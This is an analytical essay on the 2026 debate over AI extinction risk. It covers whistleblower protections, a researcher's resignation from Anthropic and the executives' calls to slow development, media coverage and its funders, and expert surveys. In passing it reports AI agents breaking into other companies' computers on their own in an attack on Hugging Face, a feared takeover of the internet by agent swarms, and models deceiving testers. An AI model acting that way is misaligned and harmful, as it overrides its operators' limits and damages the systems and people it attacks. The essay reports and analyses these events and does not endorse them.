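California's SB 53 grants part of what they wanted. Developers of the largest models may not use contracts or punishment to stop certain employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

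But these provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They also protect only reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. They don't protect an employee whose job is to train models, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper.

European law offers more protection on that last point. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Under the Act's timetable, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered such reports since August 2026. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. They must still be reporting a breach of the law, and it is doubtful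 that the directive would help an employee in San Francisco much.

The United States has no federal equivalent of California's SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report dangers as well as violations, and companies could not make them waive that protection. Like SB 53, it would cover reports to officials and managers but not to the press.

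### The employees' letter of July 2026

Two years after *A Right to Warn*, far more employees openly signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories from the leading AI companies. The signatories wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

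Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the joint statement. Employees take little risk in signing what their bosses have signed. The request was also mild, since the signatories wanted the means to slow development, not a slowdown, and their statement did not mention extinction. Some went much further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own. Serving employees had therefore already said in public much of what became famous in September.

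### 8 to 13 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician with almost no public profile, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model gets its basic abilities from huge quantities of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes much of his thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

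He criticised OpenAI because, he wrote, many people there did not understand what was at stake. He criticised Anthropic's staff because they did understand, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build advanced AI first. According to NDTV, he added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low.

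On Wednesday 9 September Coxon gave an interview to the news site Axios (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). The same day Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without better alignment. By Thursday politicians in Washington and London were responding. Coxon also spoke to CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED over those days.

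His interviews were more careful than his thread. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction "right now", because current models could at worst hack something and do a lot of damage to infrastructure. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. According to the Greek site Reporter.gr, he told the Wall Street Journal that he found the company's safety work sincere. These remarks seem to conflict with his statement that neither company is acting responsibly, but he seems to think it is irresponsible to enter the race at all, however careful the company is. He also said that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

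Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower". He told the Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately. The staff provisions of SB 53 would probably not have covered him anyway, because he worked on training rather than safety and spoke to the public. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit papers may have helped him more. He left OpenAI in 2026 and still owns shares in it. If he had signed the version OpenAI used before 2024, he could have lost those shares for what he said about the company.

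On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

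His plan has three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

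Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, giving evaluators access. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Their access would make it easier to check a promise to slow down, but it does not oblige Anthropic to train any model more slowly. The second step, an agreement among rivals to hold back their products, could need the government's help because competition law may forbid it.

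Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he also says slowing down now would give the public time to deliberate, and a pause in 2023 would have done that too.

The same day, Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company rents computing capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. On Sunday, Altman added that companies do not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but warned against leaving control of AI to a few organisations.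 The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. They agree about the danger, but Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They also differ on who should decide. Coxon had called entering the race a gamble "that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the workplace chat program. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan. He accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially if it is led by a company that he thinks is winning the race and that was preparing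 to go public.

### Why this warning spread further

Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within a day, but more senior people had given much the same warning before. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts that post's views at 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that the world was "in peril", and his warning drew about a million views in 48 hours.

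The summer's incidents are part of the explanation. Leike and Sharma resigned before the public had heard of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers on their own. By September, readers had a real event to connect with the forecast, as they had with global warming in 1988. But the incidents can't be the whole explanation, because the employees' letter also followed the Hugging Face attack and had no comparable effect.

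The letter may have made it normal for AI company staff to talk about slowing down. But a thousand signatures under a request for "technical and governance tools" make a less dramatic story than one young man giving up his job, and the letter did not mention death.

Coxon's forfeited shares made the story stronger. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there vest after six, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence against the theory that he was advertising Anthropic. But the forfeiture can't explain the thread's early spread, because the thread already had more than 115 million views when Mills published the news on the evening of 9 September. Kokotajlo had also been ready to give up far more in 2024 without attracting comparable attention.

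Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, which complicates the picture of sacrifice. When the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why at Stanford University in November, Coxon gave the answer that became the title of NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, and agreed that it was "blood money". Keeping the shares makes it easier to call him a hypocrite, but it doesn't give him a reason to exaggerate, since they would probably lose value if the public took his warning seriously. Coxon also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying and doing safety research. He still wanted AI development to slow down, as the headline *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) shows.

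Hubinger's reply probably did the most to distinguish this resignation from earlier ones. Axios judges that it made the warning "vastly more explosive". The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations. A company can dismiss one departing employee, but doing so is much harder when the person leading its alignment research agrees with him and adds a number.

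Hubinger confirmed only what people at Anthropic believe and that they have no plan for superintelligence, not that the company was acting irresponsibly. He and Coxon also used different time spans. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves a little over four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" means ten. Paddo merged the two, summarising Hubinger's estimate as over 10 percent "this decade". In an Associated Press report, Veiga attributed a 10 percent estimate to Coxon, although other accounts attribute it to Hubinger and quote no figure from the thread. Both errors made Coxon's warning sound more precise than it was.

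Not all the witnesses were independent. Lichtenberg lists Joe Benton, who called the thread "broadly accurate", among Anthropic's safety researchers. But Hindustan Times reports that Benton had left for METR in late August, and that he and Coxon had competed on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton was well placed to judge because he had worked on safety at Anthropic. But nobody has polled the staff of these companies, and a few public replies can't show how common the belief is.

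Critics also attacked Coxon himself. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. That is a fair objection to treating him as a forecaster, but it doesn't answer his claim about what his colleagues believe, which he could learn just by working with them. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) repeats a report that he had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. He more likely worked there for four months, which still limits his account of the company to a single summer. He gives that figure himself, and it fits the May starting date that Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* takes from the Washington Post.

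Finally, Coxon had help. He told CNN that he had revised the thread several times with a friend and hoped it would go "a bit viral". Kleine Zeitung reports that he asked about ten people to share it, and that Kokotajlo passed it to his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. According to paddo, sceptics found that the Wall Street Journal had published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at safety nonprofits, some with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly amplified what he said. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked members of that community for advice afterwards. Such preparation is normal for anyone who wants a resignation noticed, and it isn't evidence either way about whether he meant what he wrote. It may explain the thread's spread in the first few hours, but safety advocates can't produce 100 million views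 at will, since they would otherwise have done so for Leike.

### What the view counts measure

| When | Reported views of Coxon's post | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | More than 110 million | Axios |
| 9 September, evening | More than 115 million | Mills |
| 10 September, afternoon | More than 150 million | Forlini (2026) |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |
| After Amodei's essay | 171 million | Kleine Zeitung |

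About two thirds of these views came on the first day, and nearly all of them came before Amodei published his essay, so the essay cannot have made the post famous.

The figure of 171 million for Coxon's post counts views, although Kleine Zeitung reports it as the number of people who read the message. X counts a view when the post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and can count the same person several times. The total also depends on how often X's ranking software shows the post. It doesn't show how many readers believed Coxon, shared the post to mock him, or had forgotten it a week later. Measuring opinion takes polls, which came afterwards. The comparison with Leike is also rough, because X changed between 2024 and 2026. The 28-fold gap is too large to attribute only to how X counts views, but it doesn't mean that 28 times as many people were persuaded.

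The heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post, but they might have spoken up that month without him, because the same incidents had alarmed them too. Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and both of the reasons he gave were older than the post. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and the company had already interrupted some of its training in August. Coxon may well have affected when the executives spoke and how bluntly, but showing that would take dated drafts or internal messages from before and after 8 September, which nobody has published.

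The same doubt applies to the largest financial decision of that week. On 12 September Altman told Fortune that selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 would be "ill-advised", given the growing concern about safety. The Israeli newspaper Globes credits Coxon in its headline with postponing a trillion-dollar share sale, but the article does not establish whether he caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. The second explanation has some support, since the company's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that the sale could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times.

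## How journalists cover the risk, and who pays for the coverage

Most people encounter the argument about AI and extinction in the news, and newsrooms need a current event to justify a story about a danger that hasn't happened. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200 between 2007 and June 2023. The earliest was about a television series. Later events that prompted coverage included the 2012 founding of a research centre at Cambridge that some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies, and the 2014 Hollywood film *Transcendence*. The film prompted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists to warn in the *Independent* against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. In 2023, coverage followed Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and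 two open letters.

Few of these events told anyone much about how AI systems behave, unlike the break-ins of 2026.

### From event to headline

The reporter then needs people to quote. Three people, none of them AI researchers, recur in Nerlich's articles: the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, Nick Bostrom and, from 2015, Elon Musk. A reporter on a deadline tends to call someone who will answer and whose name readers know, and each appearance makes the next one more likely.

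Dissenters appeared less often. Nerlich thought Nigel Shadbolt, an AI expert at Oxford, was a lone voice in 2015 when he said that even "dumb-smart" programs could become an existential risk at scale, since Ebola does its damage without thinking. But he looks isolated partly because she searched for articles that used the phrase "existential risk". Such articles usually report someone raising the alarm, and her search would have missed sceptical articles that never used the phrase.

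Editors usually write the headlines, which have little room for conditions. In June 2023 many papers reported a warning from an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that within two years AI could become powerful enough to kill many people. The warning was about capability, but readers could easily take it as a forecast of deaths. In a cartoon from around that time, a man in a pub has heard that AI could kill humans within two years and is pleased that he can stop worrying about climate change. A short line can still distinguish a catastrophic risk from an existential one. The same week, the *Independent* quoted Rees as saying that AI poses a threat on the scale of a pandemic but won't end humanity.

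### Why balance and verification are hard here

Reporters learn to give both sides of a dispute and to weigh them by the evidence. For years, many climate reporters skipped the weighing and gave a few dissenters as much space as the great majority of climate scientists, so readers came away thinking the field was split. On AI, however, eminent researchers do disagree about the risk of extinction, and no body of results shows which side is right. Giving Hinton and Yann LeCun equal space reports that disagreement honestly, but it can also suggest that the odds are about even, which doesn't follow. Covering only two sides also leaves out people who fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus but think rogue machines are a fantasy.

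Readers would benefit more from knowing what two experts disagree about. It may be whether AI systems will have goals of their own, or only whether anyone will notice those goals in time. A reporter can ask each expert what result would change their mind.

Verifying a forecast is harder still. A reporter can check some of its premises, such as whether a model really deceived its testers and whether anyone else has repeated the test, but this takes technical knowledge and often access that only the company can give. Writing about the forecaster is much quicker, which is why many stories do that. Reporters tried to check Jacob Coxon's sincerity by looking at his shares and dates of employment, but a forecaster's sincerity doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

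### Two older counts

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched the more than three million articles the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to rate each one for optimism or pessimism and for particular hopes and fears. Coverage of AI was at its lowest in 1995 and rose steeply after 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI also grew, to more than three times its 1980s level.

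That tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three raters thought it expressed that fear. When they tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the flagged paragraphs turned out not to express it. The paper's title also overstates what the study measured, since newspaper articles show what journalists wrote and not what the public thought.

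Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, had taken part in the history he was measuring. In 2008 and 2009 he had helped lead a study of AI's long-term effects, which included a meeting at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. He and Fast mention a front-page story about the AI meeting among the events that came before the rise in coverage.

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford published a study of eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Its press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles. The press release also reports that 33 percent of the articles used industry sources, while the institute's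 later *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33 percent of the individual sources came from industry. The second version fits better with the abstract of Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which also counts sources. In both versions, industry's share is nearly twice academia's.

J. Scott Brennen, the lead author, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter with only an afternoon to write a story will find it easier to rewrite an announcement than to question it. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they describe the habits newsrooms brought to the subject in 2023 and can't show how newsrooms cover it now.

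### How much coverage concerns catastrophe

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk and sort them into one or more categories each.

| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | What it includes |
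|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, deception in politics |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, help with making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, carbon emissions |

The 7.2 percent is a share of the articles that reported harms. As a share of all the AI articles in the sample, the figure is about 2.8 percent, or nearly 1,200 articles. The existential category is also narrower than catastrophic risk, because it leaves out help with biological weapons, which is counted under content safety. Far from all the content safety articles were about weapons, but even if they all had been, the two categories together would make up less than 16 percent of the articles on harms.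 Jobs and other economic risks alone accounted for 25 percent.

These figures are approximate. GPT-4o's categories often differed from the human coders', and Allaham and colleagues kept only the six in which it identified at least 70 percent of what the humans had marked. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so much of the subscription press is missing. A front-page article also counts the same as one that hardly anybody opened, so the extinction statement of May 2023 probably got more attention than a few percent of articles suggests.

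Among articles on harms, 9.1 percent in right-leaning outlets covered existential risk, somewhat more than the 6.8 percent in left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets covered environmental harm more, at 2.4 percent compared with 0.7. European and Middle Eastern outlets had the highest share of articles on existential risk, about 9 percent, and African outlets had the lowest.

A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered six countries, used a different set of categories and looked more closely at politics. It found that 43 percent of the articles in right-leaning American outlets raised malicious use of AI and 26 percent raised socioeconomic and environmental harm. In left-leaning outlets, the figures were 36 and 37 percent. On malicious use, right-leaning outlets worried about officials making AI "woke",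 and left-leaning ones about AI spreading far-right propaganda. Very few articles mentioned terrorists seeking biological weapons.

The two sides also differed in how they covered AI safety, with right-leaning outlets describing machines annihilating humankind and left-leaning ones describing chatbots with weak safeguards. This last contrast comes from chosen examples, not a count, and the right-leaning group had only about 460 articles. Roughly 20 percent of the American articles on harms mentioned AI safety failures, but that figure overstates the share about catastrophe because it includes many articles about unreliable chatbots.

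The two studies have the same team, period and method, so neither independently confirms the other. Up to October 2024, when both end, news outlets reported far more on jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination than on extinction. Extinction's share of the coverage may well have risen in 2026.

### Money from people who fear the technology

Covering AI well takes time and expertise, and many newsrooms are cutting staff. Donors and AI companies have offered to help.

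The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms covering AI. Its *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom such as *Time* or CBS News. Stipends for the 2026 fellowship ranged from $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for senior fellows, according to its *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025). The programme had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Tarbell also gives separate reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* lists six preferred subjects for these grants, including AI developments in China and accountability reporting on the leading AI companies.

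Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a grants database compiled from public sources, lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funds much of the nonprofit work on AI safety, gave 89 percent. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Cambridge centre, gave 8 percent, and the Future of Life Institute gave about 1 percent, or $150,000. In October 2026 Tarbell announced at least $10 million more in grants for newsrooms, media ventures and series by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). The first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

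Tarbell says it keeps a firewall between its donors and its fellows' work, and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News in the autumn of 2025 about a Tarbell fellow's story, which reported that the company had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. The Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors, was among the groups in the story, and NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

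OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the owner of the Verge said the fellows work under those outlets' editors. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he advised editors to think twice before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor itself briefly had a fellow, but ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

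The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the critics' case more fully. Its review found that AI safety and regulation were among the 2025 fellows' most frequent subjects. But most of the examples it lists are present-day harms, such as eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating and energy use, which one would not expect from a campaign about extinction. The review also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have covered similar subjects.

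### Money from the companies

AI companies pay news organisations for access to their articles, and some fund journalism directly. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports that over two years OpenAI is giving the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology. The first agreement, in 2023, provided $5 million plus $5 million in credits. OpenAI also supports several big city newspapers through the Lenfest Institute, and has paid for Axios to open in cities including Pittsburgh and Kansas City. It is also fighting copyright suits from the *New York Times* and other papers.

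Much of this money helps newsrooms use AI rather than paying anyone to write about AI risk. If it influences coverage, it would do so by making newsrooms dependent, since an editor whose local edition relies on OpenAI may hesitate to run a hostile story even if nobody asks them not to. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, so the money hasn't prevented all critical coverage there, but one story can't show whether the outlet avoided others.

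In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology that runs for three hours every weekday (OpenAI, 2026). *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (KIOS, 2026) describes its hosts as former start-up founders who bang a giant gong to celebrate their guests' good news. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) cites a reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and an audience of about 70,000 per show. The price is several times the total the database records for Tarbell, although a purchase price goes to the sellers and doesn't pay for reporting.

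OpenAI promised that TBPN, the talk show it bought, would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. The same announcement said the show would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and that its team would help with the company's communications. Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more people recognised it as independent (*OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem*, 2026). Sam Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, 2026). But the show is closing its advertising business, which had been on track to earn $30 million that year (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman's OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*), so it now depends on OpenAI instead of many sponsors.

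The funders are not simply for or against the AI industry. Tani notes that Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Other philanthropic money funds reporting on present harms. According to Otoibhi's *Pulitzer Center opens applications for AI Accountability Fellowships*, the center offers reporters up to $25,000 to investigate AI in policing, healthcare, hiring and welfare.

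### What the safeguards can prevent

Disclosure helps readers allow for a funder's interest only if they see it. NBC added its note after publication, too late for the first readers. The note named the Future of Life Institute because the institute was in the story. If newsrooms disclose only donors who appear in a story, most fellows' articles will not mention Coefficient Giving, which supplies nearly all of Tarbell's money. Axios did better when it ended its report on OpenAI's grants by stating what OpenAI pays for at Axios. Newsrooms also need to disclose their owners' interests. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reporting that the *Washington Post* ran editorials in favour of data centres, often without making clear that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, which builds them.

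Many nonprofit newsrooms promise a firewall that stops donors from ordering or blocking stories. Proof News uses standard wording that separates coverage decisions from "sources of all revenue". But donors can have a large effect before any coverage decision is made. Tarbell chooses the fellows, trains them and names the subjects it wants its grants to cover. It says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But its recruitment post, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, also says that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which sounds more like a campaigner's reason for funding journalism than an editor's. Funders can also have many applicants to choose from. More than 2,200 people applied for ten places on a fellowship programme run by the specialist site Tech Policy Press (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *Tech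 Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*). With that much choice, a funder could get the coverage it wanted through its selection of fellows, without giving them instructions.

At TBPN the firewall is weaker, because the same team makes the show and advises the owner on its publicity.

The host's editor can reject a weak story, demand another source or cut an exaggerated claim. This protects the accuracy of each article but does little to limit how many articles are about AI. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. If outside money pays for an AI reporter while the newsroom loses reporters on other subjects, AI gets a larger share of the coverage even if every story is fair. Agenda-setting research suggests that donors could have the most influence through this shift in coverage, which none of the three safeguards addresses.

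Funding doesn't make a story false. OpenAI's complaint gave readers a reason to examine NBC's article more closely, but no reason to think the legal threats hadn't happened.

### Newsletters, podcasts and video

Specialist outlets can assume that readers know what a system card is, and can return to a subject every week without waiting for an event. They can also state their views openly. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states the newsletter's view that AI capable of transforming society may be close and could pose large risks, and names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Transformer takes no advertising and bars its staff from owning shares in the companies they cover. Its editor used to run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism and is now on the leadership team of Tarbell, which publishes the newsletter. Readers can take these views and ties into account,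 but most of them were already interested in the subject, so a newsletter does little to reach people who aren't.

Podcasts reach more of those people and give a guest time to explain. In October 2026 Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI. Robinson called the technology an "alien mind", and Klein pressed him to define the phrase. Leeman (2026) then used it in the headline *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'*. People who saw only the headline got the phrase without Klein's questions.

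Companies and investors use the same formats to avoid questions they dislike, which Futrelle calls "going direct". He considers Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that lost patience with the press and hired its own journalists, the keenest practitioner. The firm's online magazine, *Future*, launched in 2021 and closed less than a year and a half later. OpenAI may have bought the show TBPN instead of starting its own because TBPN already had a following.

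An outlet that publishes directly to its audience online still depends on whoever runs the platform it uses. TBPN streams mostly on YouTube and X, and Musk, who owns X, has sued OpenAI. The Pulitzer Center says X has suppressed links to news sites and suspended reporters' accounts.

People are also starting to get their news through AI companies' products. Chatbots and search engines increasingly answer questions with a summary, so fewer people go on to read the article. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) cites Reuters Institute research showing that only 6 percent of people use AI for news every week, but that this share doubled in a year. When one of them asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous, the company that made the chatbot has an interest in the answer. Outsiders could check for bias by asking several companies' chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers with the original reporting.

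## How universities and expert surveys handle disagreement

Reporters who want a neutral assessment of the argument that AI could cause human extinction usually turn to a university or a survey of AI researchers. Academics can spend years on a question, and those with permanent posts won't lose their jobs over the answer. But several of the university centres that specialise in existential risk have depended on donors who already fear it. Surveys reach thousands of researchers outside those centres, though their results often seem to contradict one another.

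### University centres and their money

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study dangers that no single department covered. In 2018 Coefficient Giving promised it up to £13.4 million. But the institute couldn't hire anyone without permission from Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed it. The faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, blaming "administrative headwinds".

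Cambridge has two centres that study risks from AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn helped found and fund, also covers pandemics and climate change. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies both present-day and distant harms. It opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research in many fields. At Berkeley, Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI started with about $5.6 million from Coefficient Giving. The Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London uses the sociology of science to study AI, and its researchers think the debate focuses too much on extinction.

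A centre set up to study extinction will mostly attract people who take the risk seriously, while a centre that studies how technologies get oversold will attract sceptics. The sharpest disagreements therefore tend to be between centres, whose researchers argue in print, often about each other's methods.

### What a journal adds

Journal reviewers, whom the authors don't choose, check an article before it is published, whereas anyone who checks a preprint or forum post does so after it is posted.

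AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It released its 2023 results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), whose abstract opened with the claim that the survey was the largest of its kind. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. Its abstract replaced that claim with a description of steps against bias and a report that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This information is more useful to readers, but newspapers had reported the survey's results long before the journal version came out.

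Forum readers can also catch mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of AI experts. It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The answer was 23 percent, which the institute's first report seemed to present as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. But every panellist could expect about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be confident that progress wouldn't be rapid. A pseudonymous critic pointed this out, and the institute corrected both the report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction came much faster than a journal's would have, but it depended on the persistence of one critic.

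Coefficient Giving has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. Grace replies that much of the money she raises for the survey goes to paying respondents $50 each, so that people with no interest in the subject will also answer.

### Four groups of surveys

The other two often-cited surveys ask about worries and beliefs instead of forecasts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers to name their greatest worry. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) tested how experts responded to arguments about safety.

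| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of those invited | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six; 10% of those invited replied | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
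| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of preprints; 7.6% of those invited began the survey | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Experts on an invited panel | Chance by 2100 that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
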